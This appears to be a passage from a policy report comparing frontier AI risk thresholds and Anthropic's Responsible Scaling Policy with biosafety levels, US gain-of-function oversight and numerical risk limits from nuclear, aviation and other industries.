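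The calculation counts whole attempts, each of which may involve thousands of messages over several months. This addresses much of the problem of repeated tries, because the classifier fails if any message in the attempt gets useful help. But it makes testing expensive. To support the figure with 95% confidence, a developer would need skilled testers to make about 600 independent, realistic attempts without a single success. Testing the classifier on 600 single prompts would be easy but would provide very little evidence for the figure.

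The inputs are also uncertain. If identity checks stopped only half of the attempts, the classifier would have to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000, and the developer would need about 3,000 test attempts. Still, to do the calculation, the developer must write down which attackers it expects, which other safeguards it is relying on and what failure rate it considers acceptable. A regulator could challenge each assumption, which is difficult if the developer says only that its safeguards are strong.

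A developer could also borrow the part of functional safety that doesn't depend on a failure rate. For the most dangerous uses, a standard might require outside reviewers to test the classifier and retest it whenever the company retrains it or changes the main model. A lower grade might require only internal tests. TS 22440 may eventually help with choosing methods, though it is being written for conventional safety functions.

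Operating experience would be less informative for an AI developer than for a chemical plant operator. Plant operators usually notice when a tank overflows, but a dangerous answer that gets past a classifier looks like any other answer in the developer's records. The developer would have to search for these misses, and even if it found none, it couldn't be sure there were none.

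## Biosafety levels and research oversight as models for AI capability thresholds

Laboratories that handle dangerous organisms work at one of four biosafety levels, and Anthropic openly based its AI Safety Levels on these in 2023. The United States separately reviews research that could make a pathogen more dangerous, and this review system works much like a capability threshold. Neither precedent limits the probability of harm, so both fit current AI policies more easily than the probability limits used in nuclear power and aviation do.

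### How biosafety levels work

US health agencies describe the four biosafety levels in a manual first published in 1984. Each level combines working practices, safety equipment and building features. A separate scale of four risk groups ranks organisms by how dangerous they are to people.

A laboratory usually starts from the organism's risk group when choosing a biosafety level, but the right level also depends on what the staff plan to do with the organism. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, US guidance allowed routine diagnostic tests at level 2 but called for level 3 when a laboratory grew the virus.

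The manual is advisory, and much of the system is enforced through conditions on funding. Institutions that take money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and do certain kinds of genetic research must follow NIH's guidelines and have a biosafety committee. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing those guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards.

The biosafety level also affects how closely outsiders watch the work. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), the draft policy would require institutions to report any incident at level 3 or 4, including potential exposures, but only some kinds of incident at level 2. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to report every security failure involving their most capable models.

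### The AI Safety Levels of 2023

Anthropic (2023) wrote in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were "modeled loosely after" the US biosafety levels.

| Level | Biosafety level | AI Safety Level in the 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organisms not known to make healthy adults ill | Models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program |
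| 2 | Agents that cause human disease and pose a moderate hazard | Models with early signs of dangerous abilities that are too unreliable to be useful |
| 3 | Agents that can cause serious or fatal disease if inhaled | Models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of autonomy |
| 4 | Agents that are often fatal and usually have no vaccine or treatment | Left undefined until Anthropic was about to train level 3 models |

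The policy required two sets of safeguards at each level. Containment measures dealt with the risks of merely having a dangerous model, which someone might steal or which might escape during internal use. Deployment measures dealt with the risks of letting people use it. Biosafety levels correspond only to the containment measures, because laboratories don't provide the dangerous pathogens they study to the public.

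Anthropic also promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build a more capable model but could not yet meet that model's safety requirements. A university without a level 4 laboratory is in a similar position, since it has to leave level 4 work to others. But the pause may not have come from biosafety. Anthropic credited the general idea of a responsible scaling policy to the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, an organisation that tests AI models. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the UK government, calls the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

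Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy pointed out that the comparison is imperfect, because the highest biosafety levels cover specific pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were for systems nobody had built. Anthropic therefore defined only the next level in detail and promised to define each later one before it was needed.

### From fixed levels to arguments

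Anthropic repeatedly revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and made it less and less like a fixed scale, but one change in the 2024 version brought it closer to biosafety practice. In the 2023 version, an AI Safety Level (ASL) could refer either to a model or to the safeguards for it. From October 2024, it referred only to the safeguards, and Anthropic listed dangerous abilities separately as capability thresholds. Biosafety likewise separates risk groups, which describe organisms, from biosafety levels, which describe laboratories.

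The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy was more flexible in other ways. It set broader standards for level 3 safeguards instead of listing specific measures, and it dropped some numerical requirements. The first policy had called for a sixfold margin in scale between a model that passed its tests and one that would be dangerous. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence.

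In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one below it, because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This is a serious objection to using biosafety levels as a model for AI, since an AI system might be very good at finding software flaws and poor at biology. A single grade would then require too much protection in one area or too little in the other.

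Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level 3 security has to stop. Anthropic reasoned that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by defeating a public model's safeguards than by having an employee steal the model. Later that month, the company applied level 3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them but could not rule this out.

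Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, as version 3.0. The company still uses ASLs as names for the protections on its existing models. For future models, it considers a list of required controls "overly rigid" and instead sets out the argument a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk. For example, once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon, the developer should make a strong case that neither access to the model nor theft of it makes a catastrophe significantly more likely.

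This approach is close to a safety case and has little in common with biosafety levels. It gives developers more freedom to use better safeguards as they appear, but it leaves outsiders without a checklist to compare a company's conduct against.

### The end of the unilateral commitment to pause

Version 3.0 also removed the promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic argued that the risk to society depends on all developers together. If one company stopped while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

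Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July and is in force in late 2026, commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Anthropic must then match their standard before continuing.

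Neither commitment would apply in what may be the most likely situation, where Anthropic has one careful rival and one careless rival, both close behind. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this is much weaker than an obligation to pause.

Anthropic has used this freedom at least once. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. Building containment before creating a hazard is good biosafety practice, and the 2023 policy could have required a similar delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but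 argues that companies need to slow down.

According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outside observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments. The company had always reserved the right to amend the policy, so the stronger complaint is that people had treated the pause commitment as a reason to trust Anthropic, and the company removed it before it had ever become difficult to keep.

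In 2023 Anthropic refused to count other companies' models as part of the baseline for marginal risk, because a rival's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable. Since version 3.0 of its policy, the company may justify going ahead partly because other developers' systems already pose similar risks. It must explain the comparison in a published report and get its board's approval if the comparison plays a major part in the decision. These checks are useful, but the 2023 rule protected better against a gradual rise in the industry's total risk.

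Biosafety levels are less likely to make a careful laboratory fall behind a careless one, because NIH applies its guidelines to every institution it funds. Anthropic borrowed the levels but had no common funder to apply them to every AI developer. It now recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is adequate.

### US oversight of dangerous pathogen research

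Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose but could also help someone cause harm. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and most of it is harmless. The American debate concerns the small part that might make a pathogen deadlier or better at spreading. That debate became urgent in 2011, when two teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, produced bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets.

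The federal government has changed its rules several times since then:

| Date | Measure | What it covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Policy on dual-use research of concern | 15 listed agents and toxins, combined with 7 kinds of experimental outcome | Review by the funding agency and a plan to reduce the risk |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible | No new federal funding |
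| December 2017 | Department of Health and Human Services review framework | Work expected to create, transfer or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Review by the department before funding |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | Two categories of research, each defined by agents and outcomes | Review by the institution and funder, plus a department-level review for the more dangerous category |
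| May 2025 | Executive order | "Dangerous gain-of-function research", defined by 7 outcomes | Suspension of funding until a new policy |
| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Apparently all pathogens, with 7 prohibited kinds of outcome | No federal funding for prohibited work, and independent review of doubtful cases |

President Trump signed the 2025 order the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace that policy, but they took almost 15 months.

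*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report from 虎嗅网, gives the fullest account of the new policy. An independent board replaces the funding agencies' own reviews, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy also bars funding for "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. Forty projects the government stopped in 2025 remain suspended, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

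Agencies had 120 days, until late November 2026, to issue detailed guidance. The government also wants to control privately funded research, but this would need legislation.

### A list of agents and a list of outcomes

Under the 2012 policy, a funding agency first checked whether a project used one of the 15 agents. If it did, the agency asked whether the work could reasonably be expected to produce one of the seven outcomes, such as making an agent resistant to treatment. Projects that met both conditions went to reviewers, who judged whether someone could directly misuse the results to cause serious harm. If so, the agency and the researchers agreed on a plan to reduce the risk, and the agency could refuse to fund the work.

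For example, a university might propose two projects on a listed bacterium. One traces how an old epidemic moved between towns, and the other might produce a strain that resists the usual drug. Only the second meets both conditions for review. A project on an unlisted bacterium would not need the review, even if it were just as likely to produce a resistant strain.

Frontier AI rules often have a similar structure. A compute threshold corresponds to the list of agents, since it is an easy way to exclude most models. A capability threshold corresponds to the outcomes, because it describes something that would be dangerous if it happened. The safeguards that follow resemble the plan to reduce risk. The trigger is only a proxy in both systems. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) makes this point about AI capabilities, and it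 applies equally to a pathogen's name.

The list was easy to apply but had gaps. It omitted the SARS and MERS viruses, for instance, which the government had to include in its funding pause two years later. The 2017 framework had no list and instead covered any project "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. This closed the gaps but made the rule harder to apply. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the department had given funding agencies no standard for interpreting the phrase.

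The 2026 policy has attracted the same complaint. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will complicate matters. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing advocate of stricter oversight, said that in practice it could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, called it an attempt to discourage all research on infectious disease.

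Anthropic's policy also moved from named tests and lists of controls towards broad questions that need expert judgement, again because specific rules missed things and went out of date. American biosafety officials can draw on reviewers outside the laboratory for that judgement. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, though outside reviewers examine some of the company's reports.

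### The dispute over the probability of a laboratory pandemic

During the funding pause, NIH commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits of the research. The firm delivered its final report in 2016. By then, scientists had published estimates of the chance that such work would start a pandemic, and these differed by a factor of millions.

Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, published theirs in 2014. They started from four infections among staff in about 2,000 laboratory-years of work with dangerous agents in the United States, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. They then assumed that an infected worker would have a 5% to 60% chance of starting a widespread outbreak if the virus were a newly transmissible flu. The yearly probability for one laboratory is therefore between

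0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 and 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012,

or roughly one pandemic in 800 to 10,000 laboratory-years. Because a flu pandemic could kill millions of people, even the lower figure implies a large number of expected deaths.

Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch bird flu experiments, replied in 2015 that general accident records were a poor guide to a modern laboratory with extra precautions. After allowing for the safeguards at his own institution, he put the likelihood at less than once in 33 billion years, at least 3 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate.

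Fouchier had a point about the data, since an average over many laboratories may overstate the risk at the best one, and four infections is a small sample. But 33 billion years is more than twice the age of the universe, and no record of experience could support such a figure. It comes from multiplying several risk reductions together, which assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but a single careless or badly trained worker can defeat several at once. Accidents at leading federal laboratories in the summer of 2014 had shown that such lapses happen.

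Gryphon avoided choosing between the estimates. It concluded that too little was known about human error in laboratories to predict how often accidents would infect staff, so it mostly estimated relative risk, comparing modified viruses with natural strains that laboratories already handled. This helped the government's biosecurity advisers, who concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. But the comparisons couldn't show whether the risk from that subset was acceptable, because the risk from the natural strains was itself unknown.

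This episode is probably the best argument from biology for using capability thresholds in AI. Laboratories have decades of accident records, a fairly well understood hazard and few ways for it to escape, yet experts still could not agree on the probability within a factor of a million. Estimates of the chance that an AI model will contribute to a pandemic involve most of the same uncertainties, as well as the intentions and skill of the people who misuse it. Koessler and colleagues' advice to use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, without relying on them alone, fits this experience.

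Gryphon's founder, Rocco Casagrande, also links the two debates. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Anthropic had hired him to test whether its chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Lessons that biosecurity experts drew for AI

The clearest attempt to apply this oversight to AI is *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), by Jaspreet Pannu, Doni Bloomfield and colleagues, including Inglesby. Its title adapts the government's phrase "dual-use research of concern".

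Pannu and colleagues argue that biologists have spent years working out which kinds of research could lead to large outbreaks, and that AI evaluators should use this experience to decide what to test for. They want evaluators to prioritize abilities that could contribute to a pandemic and to test for them before release, while there is still time to add safeguards. They also want the list of abilities to stay narrow so that it doesn't obstruct the many useful applications of AI in biology.

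This use of the precedent is sensible because it adopts the outcomes but not the list of agents. An AI model that could help make any pathogen more transmissible would be dangerous whichever organism an evaluator chose for the test. However, the proposal covers only biological risks, and research oversight has no existing list of outcomes for cyberattacks or for models that evade human control.

The government's 2024 policy encouraged institutions to watch for computer models that could help design dangerous agents. This extended research oversight to some AI tools but did not set a threshold for AI models in general.

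Other similarities are weaker evidence. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the term "dual-use foundation model" for large models that might, among other things, make it much easier for non-experts to develop biological weapons. "Dual-use" is also a standard term in export control, so the drafters may not have taken it from biology. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

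### Where the comparison with pathogens breaks down

Biosafety officials can usually assign an organism to a risk group before a laboratory orders it, because doctors have seen what it does to people. But AI developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, add that older industries gradually improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, and that AI developers may not be able to do the same if the first serious AI accident is irreversible.

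Defenders of the comparison can reply that biologists also sometimes have to choose safeguards before they fully understand a hazard. The virus that caused Covid-19 had no assigned risk group when it emerged, so officials chose a provisional biosafety level and adjusted the guidance as they learned more. Reviewers of gain-of-function research have to judge organisms that don't exist yet. AI developers can also test models during training and apply stronger safeguards when the results are unclear, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

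Virus research is a better precedent for being cautious about training runs than for predicting their results. A virologist who modifies a known virus usually has a particular change in mind, and related viruses give some idea of what to expect. A training run improves many abilities at once, including some the developer wasn't trying to improve. Someone deciding whether to approve a run in advance would therefore have much less evidence than someone reviewing a virus experiment.

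Pathogens and model weights also differ in how they can be copied. A laboratory can lock up its samples and count them, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice. Pathogens can also multiply after they escape, and researchers can publish a genome as easily as a company can publish weights, which is why dual-use policy covers information as well as organisms. But using a genetic sequence takes laboratory skills and materials that governments can try to control, while running a stolen model takes only computers, though the largest models may need many.

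American biosecurity rules also guard against insiders more strictly than Anthropic's level 3 standard does. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. People who want access to the most dangerous agents must now pass a federal security check. Anthropic's reasons for excluding sophisticated insiders from the standard may be sound for a model the public can already use through a website, but they become weaker as models become more valuable to steal.

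Containment also means something different for a product. Anthropic sells access to the same model it is trying to contain, whereas a vaccine maker sells something much safer than the virus it started from. Hosting a model on a company's own servers can fairly be described as a form of containment, since customers never receive the weights, but biosafety levels have no equivalent to publishing the weights.

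Finally, American oversight of pathogen research works mostly by attaching conditions to public money. Private companies pay for most frontier AI development, so a government can't simply withhold a grant from a developer that ignores the rules. Biology has the same gap on a smaller scale, since even the strict 2026 policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories unless Congress acts. Opponents of the gain-of-function restrictions have also warned that the work could move to other countries, where the rules don't apply, much as Anthropic warned that less careful developers would take the lead if it paused alone.

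## What published proposals for AI risk thresholds took from other industries

In 2024 and 2025, researchers published several designs for AI risk thresholds that explicitly drew on other industries. Unlike biosafety levels, most of these designs try to use probabilities in decisions. The researchers borrowed methods for analysing accidents, procedures and job roles, but none recommended using a probability from another industry as the limit for AI.

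### How regulators choose a limit

Koessler and colleagues found no good general guidance on setting risk thresholds, so they reviewed the thresholds used in aviation, nuclear power, space flight, shipping, and the transport and storage of hazardous materials. The review wasn't systematic, so it gives only a rough idea of how common each practice is.

Regulators in other industries seem to have chosen their risk thresholds in three main ways. Some, including Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), look at revealed preferences, meaning the risks that people already accept. Most appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and only a few seem to have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis.

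The evidence for copying is strongest for the widely shared limit on individual risk, though some regulators may have settled on that round number independently. The limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people show much less agreement:

| Activity | Unacceptable above (per year) | Acceptable below (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Transport of dangerous substances, UK | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |
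| Nuclear power, Netherlands | 1 in 1 billion | none stated |

Koessler and colleagues cite a survey by Sandia National Laboratories, an American research centre, for the British and Swiss figures. A yearly risk of 1 in 10 million would be acceptable under the British rule but 100 times the Swiss upper limit. Part of the gap may come from scope, since a limit for one tunnel should be stricter than one for traffic across a whole country.

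The Dutch figure follows from a formula. An accident that kills 10 × N people may have a yearly probability of at most 10^-5 ÷ N². For 1,000 deaths, N is 100, and the limit is

10^-5 ÷ 100² = 10^-9.

Dividing by N² makes the rule stricter for larger accidents. The rule allows accidents that kill 10 people to cause up to 10^-4 expected deaths a year, but limits accidents that kill 1,000 to 10^-6.

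Shipping is the main exception to the habit of copying, although its regulators took their ratio of benefits to deaths from aviation, measuring benefits by company revenue. If airlines earned $1 billion for every death they caused, a type of ship that earned $200 million a year would be allowed one expected death every five years.

By the same invented ratio, an AI company with revenue of $50 billion would be allowed to cause 50 expected deaths a year, while a developer that gave a useful model away would be allowed none. Koessler and colleagues similarly warn that revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

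They nevertheless think regulators may need cost-benefit analysis for AI, since there may be no other industry with comparable benefits. They also suggest comparative studies of other industries' thresholds, but the same doubt about comparable benefits would apply to any figure from those studies.

### What a borrowed figure has to specify

The review also shows that a regulator has to decide much more than the number. A limit's strictness depends on how many hazards it covers, as the merged US rocket-launch limits showed. An AI regulator might set separate limits for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. If it later added limits for three more risks at the same level, it would double the total risk it allowed, unless it tightened each limit.

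A limit also needs to specify a time period. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would fit companies' yearly business cycle, but a group might take several years to develop a biological weapon, in which case the harm would fall outside that period. The limit may also need to count harm anywhere in the world.

Setting a threshold also requires deciding which harms count as caused by the model. Koessler and colleagues start from the legal test of whether the harm would have happened without the model. This test would include a vast number of cases in which the model contributed only slightly. One option is to count only direct effects, which would include harm to users and harm caused by criminals who use the model, but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

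Koessler and colleagues propose softer consequences for exceeding a limit than most industries impose, at least while AI risk estimates remain unreliable. A company over the limit might have to inform its board or a regulator, or run more tests with outside evaluators. The regulator might also have a veto.

Under this proposal, risk thresholds would inform capability thresholds but not determine them. A company could therefore keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimates suggest is too lax, if it had good reasons to distrust the estimates or if the model's abilities would bring substantial benefits. The exception for benefits is a large departure from the British approach, in which benefits don't ordinarily excuse a risk above the upper limit. A company under commercial pressure could use either exception to avoid tightening its threshold.

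### Paired indicators for risk and safeguards

Campos and colleagues propose a closer copy of industrial risk management. Society, or for now the developer, would set a risk tolerance, which the developer would then translate into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a proxy for danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as how often users get past them. For each level of danger, the developer would have to reach a matching level of safeguards or stop development until it could.

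Any two of risk tolerance, safeguards and model capability determine the third. For example, a developer that has set its risk tolerance and measured its safeguards can work out how capable it can allow a model to be. Campos and colleagues think this will be the usual case, because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks.

The paper uses a fictional rule to illustrate the link between test scores, security measures and risk. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. A footnote acknowledges that such links are hard to establish with current methods. The security level in the example is also meant to prevent theft of the model, so it would do little to stop a paying customer from misusing it.

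One proposal favors expressing risk tolerance as probability multiplied by severity. This treats a 1% chance of $500 million in damage and a 0.001% chance of $500 billion as equal, since both have an expected cost of $5 million. Under a rule like the Dutch one, damage 1,000 times as large would have to be a million times less likely. The choice matters a great deal for AI because most of the concern is about very large harms.

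Campos and colleagues borrowed methods from nuclear power and aviation for tracing how accidents happen. They also borrowed a division of roles from banks and other listed companies, in which a senior manager is responsible for each risk, a chief risk officer challenges that manager without making the decision, and auditors report to the board. They recommend doing most of the risk management work before the final training run, partly because commercial pressure is greater when a release is near.

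Campos and colleagues also want developers to justify any significant departure from the risk norms of other industries, for instance through a cost-benefit analysis. This is a sensible way to use a precedent without assuming that it fits. But a developer would have to know which norm to start from. If it could choose between the British and Swiss limits for 1,000 deaths, it could pick the looser British one and have much less to justify.

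### A worked example

Suppose a regulator borrows the British upper limit for 1,000 deaths. One developer's model would then be allowed to add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Apart from this limit, the numbers in the example are invented.

Touzet and colleagues describe a formula by Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies the probabilities that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. The calculation below has a similar form but uses the number of attempts per year.

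| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly limit | 1 in 10,000 | Published, but its use for AI is a judgement |
| Serious attempts a year that involve the model | 1 | Guess |
| Share of attempts that get past the safeguards | 1 in 10 | Partly testable, partly a guess |
| Chance that a finished weapon kills 1,000 or more | 1 in 10 | Guess |

The model's help may then raise an attempt's chance of producing a weapon by at most

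0.0001 ÷ (1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.01,

or one percentage point.

No ordinary capability test measures that increase, so the developer needs another link. Murray (2025), whose method Touzet and colleagues describe, showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that an AI model could solve. The experts then estimated how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete one step of an attack. Suppose biologists did something similar with a test of laboratory knowledge and gave these average answers:

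| Model's test score | Estimated increase in an attempt's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 50% | 0.5 percentage points |
| 60% | 1 percentage point |
| 70% | 3 percentage points |
| 80% | 10 percentage points |

The capability threshold is therefore a score of 60%. The developer can measure the score well, but everything that connects it to the yearly limit is at least partly a guess.

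Small changes in the guesses change the threshold a lot. If half of the attempts got past the safeguards, the permitted increase would be 0.2 percentage points and the threshold would fall to 40%. If only 1 in 100 weapons killed 1,000 people, the threshold would rise to 80%. If each of the three guesses could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, the permitted increase could be anything from 0.008 to 125 percentage points, though no model could add more than 100.

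The choice of precedent matters even more. Under the Swiss upper limit, the permitted increase would be 0.00001 percentage points. Nobody could detect such a small effect, so in practice a developer would have to treat any useful help as too much.

### Who sets the limit

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, focuses more on who makes the decisions than on calculations. It compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. Behrens and Özcan chose these industries because all four can harm the public, sometimes across borders, and have well-developed systems for managing risk.

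In all four industries, public authorities define acceptable risk and companies have to show that their products meet the definition. Inspectors check again after a product is on sale or a plant is running. Behrens and Özcan found that AI companies defined acceptable risk themselves, often vaguely, and had no duty to demonstrate safety before a release.

Rival AI companies could respond differently to the same danger, whereas nuclear operators in the same country have to follow the same rules. Behrens and Özcan compared the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI as they stood in October 2024. If a model could help a science student make a dangerous pathogen, Anthropic's policy called for stopping both development and release. OpenAI's policy ruled out release but allowed development to continue, even though someone might steal an unreleased model.

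Food regulation is a useful precedent that AI researchers seldom discuss. Regulators limit the amount of pesticide that may remain in food, and an inspector can measure the residue without estimating how many people will fall ill. A capability threshold similarly replaces an estimate of harm with something evaluators can test. However, AI researchers have little evidence linking test scores to attacks, unlike toxicologists, who have good evidence linking doses to illness.

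Food manufacturers have to identify the points in production where they can prevent or reduce a hazard, and show that they control those points. An AI developer could do the same for training, release and account monitoring without first agreeing on a probability of harm.

Medicines are a weaker precedent. Regulators weigh a drug's benefits against its side effects, but the patient who risks those side effects also hopes to be cured, whereas the victim of an AI-assisted attack may have gained nothing from the model. AI regulators could still copy the continuous monitoring of medicines, which lets a drug regulator revise its decision as doctors report problems.

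Behrens and Özcan make the nuclear precedent sound stricter than it is. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses its core-damage figure only as a benchmark for its rules, but they write that operators are required to meet it. They also expand ALARP as "As Low As Reasonably Possible" instead of "Practicable", which suggests a heavier duty. These mistakes don't undermine their main point, since both the American and British regulators can refuse a licence.

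They warn against relying on self-regulation, citing the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when American regulators trusted banks to assess their own risks. They propose no numerical threshold for AI. They see acceptable risk as a judgement about what the public will give up for access to a technology, and think governments should make it, ideally together.

### Margins of safety

Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, drew on several industries but were not ready to recommend any single method of assessing AI risk. In one of their examples, the US Food and Drug Administration assesses faulty medical devices by considering how likely a device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to hurt the patient, and how many patients are exposed. They also note that the Federal Aviation Administration tries to prevent misuse by controlling access and screening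 staff.

"Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence" recommends "good, not perfect" thresholds. Because evidence about AI risks is scarce and some harms would be devastating, it favors having developers adopt rough limits early and err on the side of safety. To allow for mistakes, it recommends margins of safety, which engineers use when they can't predict exactly how a structure will behave.

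The proposals include safety margins in several forms. A developer should generally act when a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk, before the increase becomes "severe". Some thresholds should apply to the model without its safeguards, because users can get around almost all of them. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, it might set the threshold halfway to the level of a human expert, since it can't withdraw the model later.

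The halfway rule is easy to understand but ambiguous. If experts score 80% on a biology test and beginners score 20%, halfway is 40% counting from zero and 50% counting from the beginners' score. Engineers can often base a safety margin on tests of how materials fail, but nobody has comparable evidence that a model halfway to expert level is safe to publish.

Another margin applies to experiments that compare people working with and without a model. Raman and colleagues note that a developer could compare either the average improvement or the top of its confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data) with the threshold. If the interval includes the threshold, they recommend a larger experiment.

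Requiring the top of the confidence interval, and not just the average, to fall below the limit can require a much larger study. Suppose the limit is an improvement of 10 percentage points, and 20% of people complete a task without the model and 26% with it. The average improvement of 6 points is under the limit. But with 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about -6 to 18 points, so the model fails the stricter test. The developer would need about 850 people in each group to bring the top of the interval below 10 points.

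These margins are the most practical part of the Berkeley proposal, because a company can adopt them without estimating a yearly probability of disaster. Raman and colleagues discuss probabilities, but they offer no definitive estimates and leave it to others to set explicit red lines. Their definition of intolerable risk also includes discrimination and economic disruption. Most industrial limits are based on deaths or physical damage, so they offer little guidance on those harms.

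### Tests that a system has to pass regardless of probability

In December 2025, Touzet and colleagues published a comparison of risk modelling in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that all five combine probabilities with deterministic tests, which a system has to pass however unlikely the tested event is.

The designer of a nuclear reactor must show that it would survive a sudden loss of coolant even if the worst single failure of a safety system happened at the same time. An aircraft manufacturer must show that an aeroplane can still climb if an engine fails at the most critical moment of take-off. Neither can avoid the test by arguing that the event is very rare.

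These tests cover only a limited list of accidents. The Three Mile Island accident involved a combination of equipment failures and human errors that had been hard to predict with deterministic analysis. Probabilistic analysis can cover thousands of such combinations, though it depends on estimates of how likely each failure is. Using both methods protects against the weaknesses of each.

Touzet and colleagues want to combine probabilistic and deterministic safety analysis for AI, as the nuclear industry does. This is a useful correction to proposals that focus on a single probability, but the deterministic part is hard to copy. Nuclear engineers can use physical laws to predict how a reactor will respond. AI developers have no equivalent for a trained model, which may refuse 10,000 dangerous requests and still answer the next one. The paper therefore calls for research into provably safe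 AI systems.

Touzet and colleagues also caution against using safety cases as a substitute for risk models. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argued that people writing a safety case tend to look for evidence that a system is safe and overlook evidence that it is not. She recommended that they try to show the system is unsafe. Touzet and colleagues recommend that developers model the risks first and use the results as evidence in a safety case.

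One proposal suggests that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. It leaves the choice of limits to policymakers.

### How developers' own risk tolerances score

Stelling and colleagues tested whether AI companies had adopted practices like these. Their assessment, first published in December 2025 and later revised, covers the 12 companies that published frontier safety frameworks after the Seoul summit. They scored each framework on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and organising responsibility for them.

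Scores run from 0%, for a practice the company doesn't mention, to 100%. One researcher initially assessed the criteria in three areas, and another initially assessed the organisational criteria. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

| Company | Overall score | Score for setting a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% |
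| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% |

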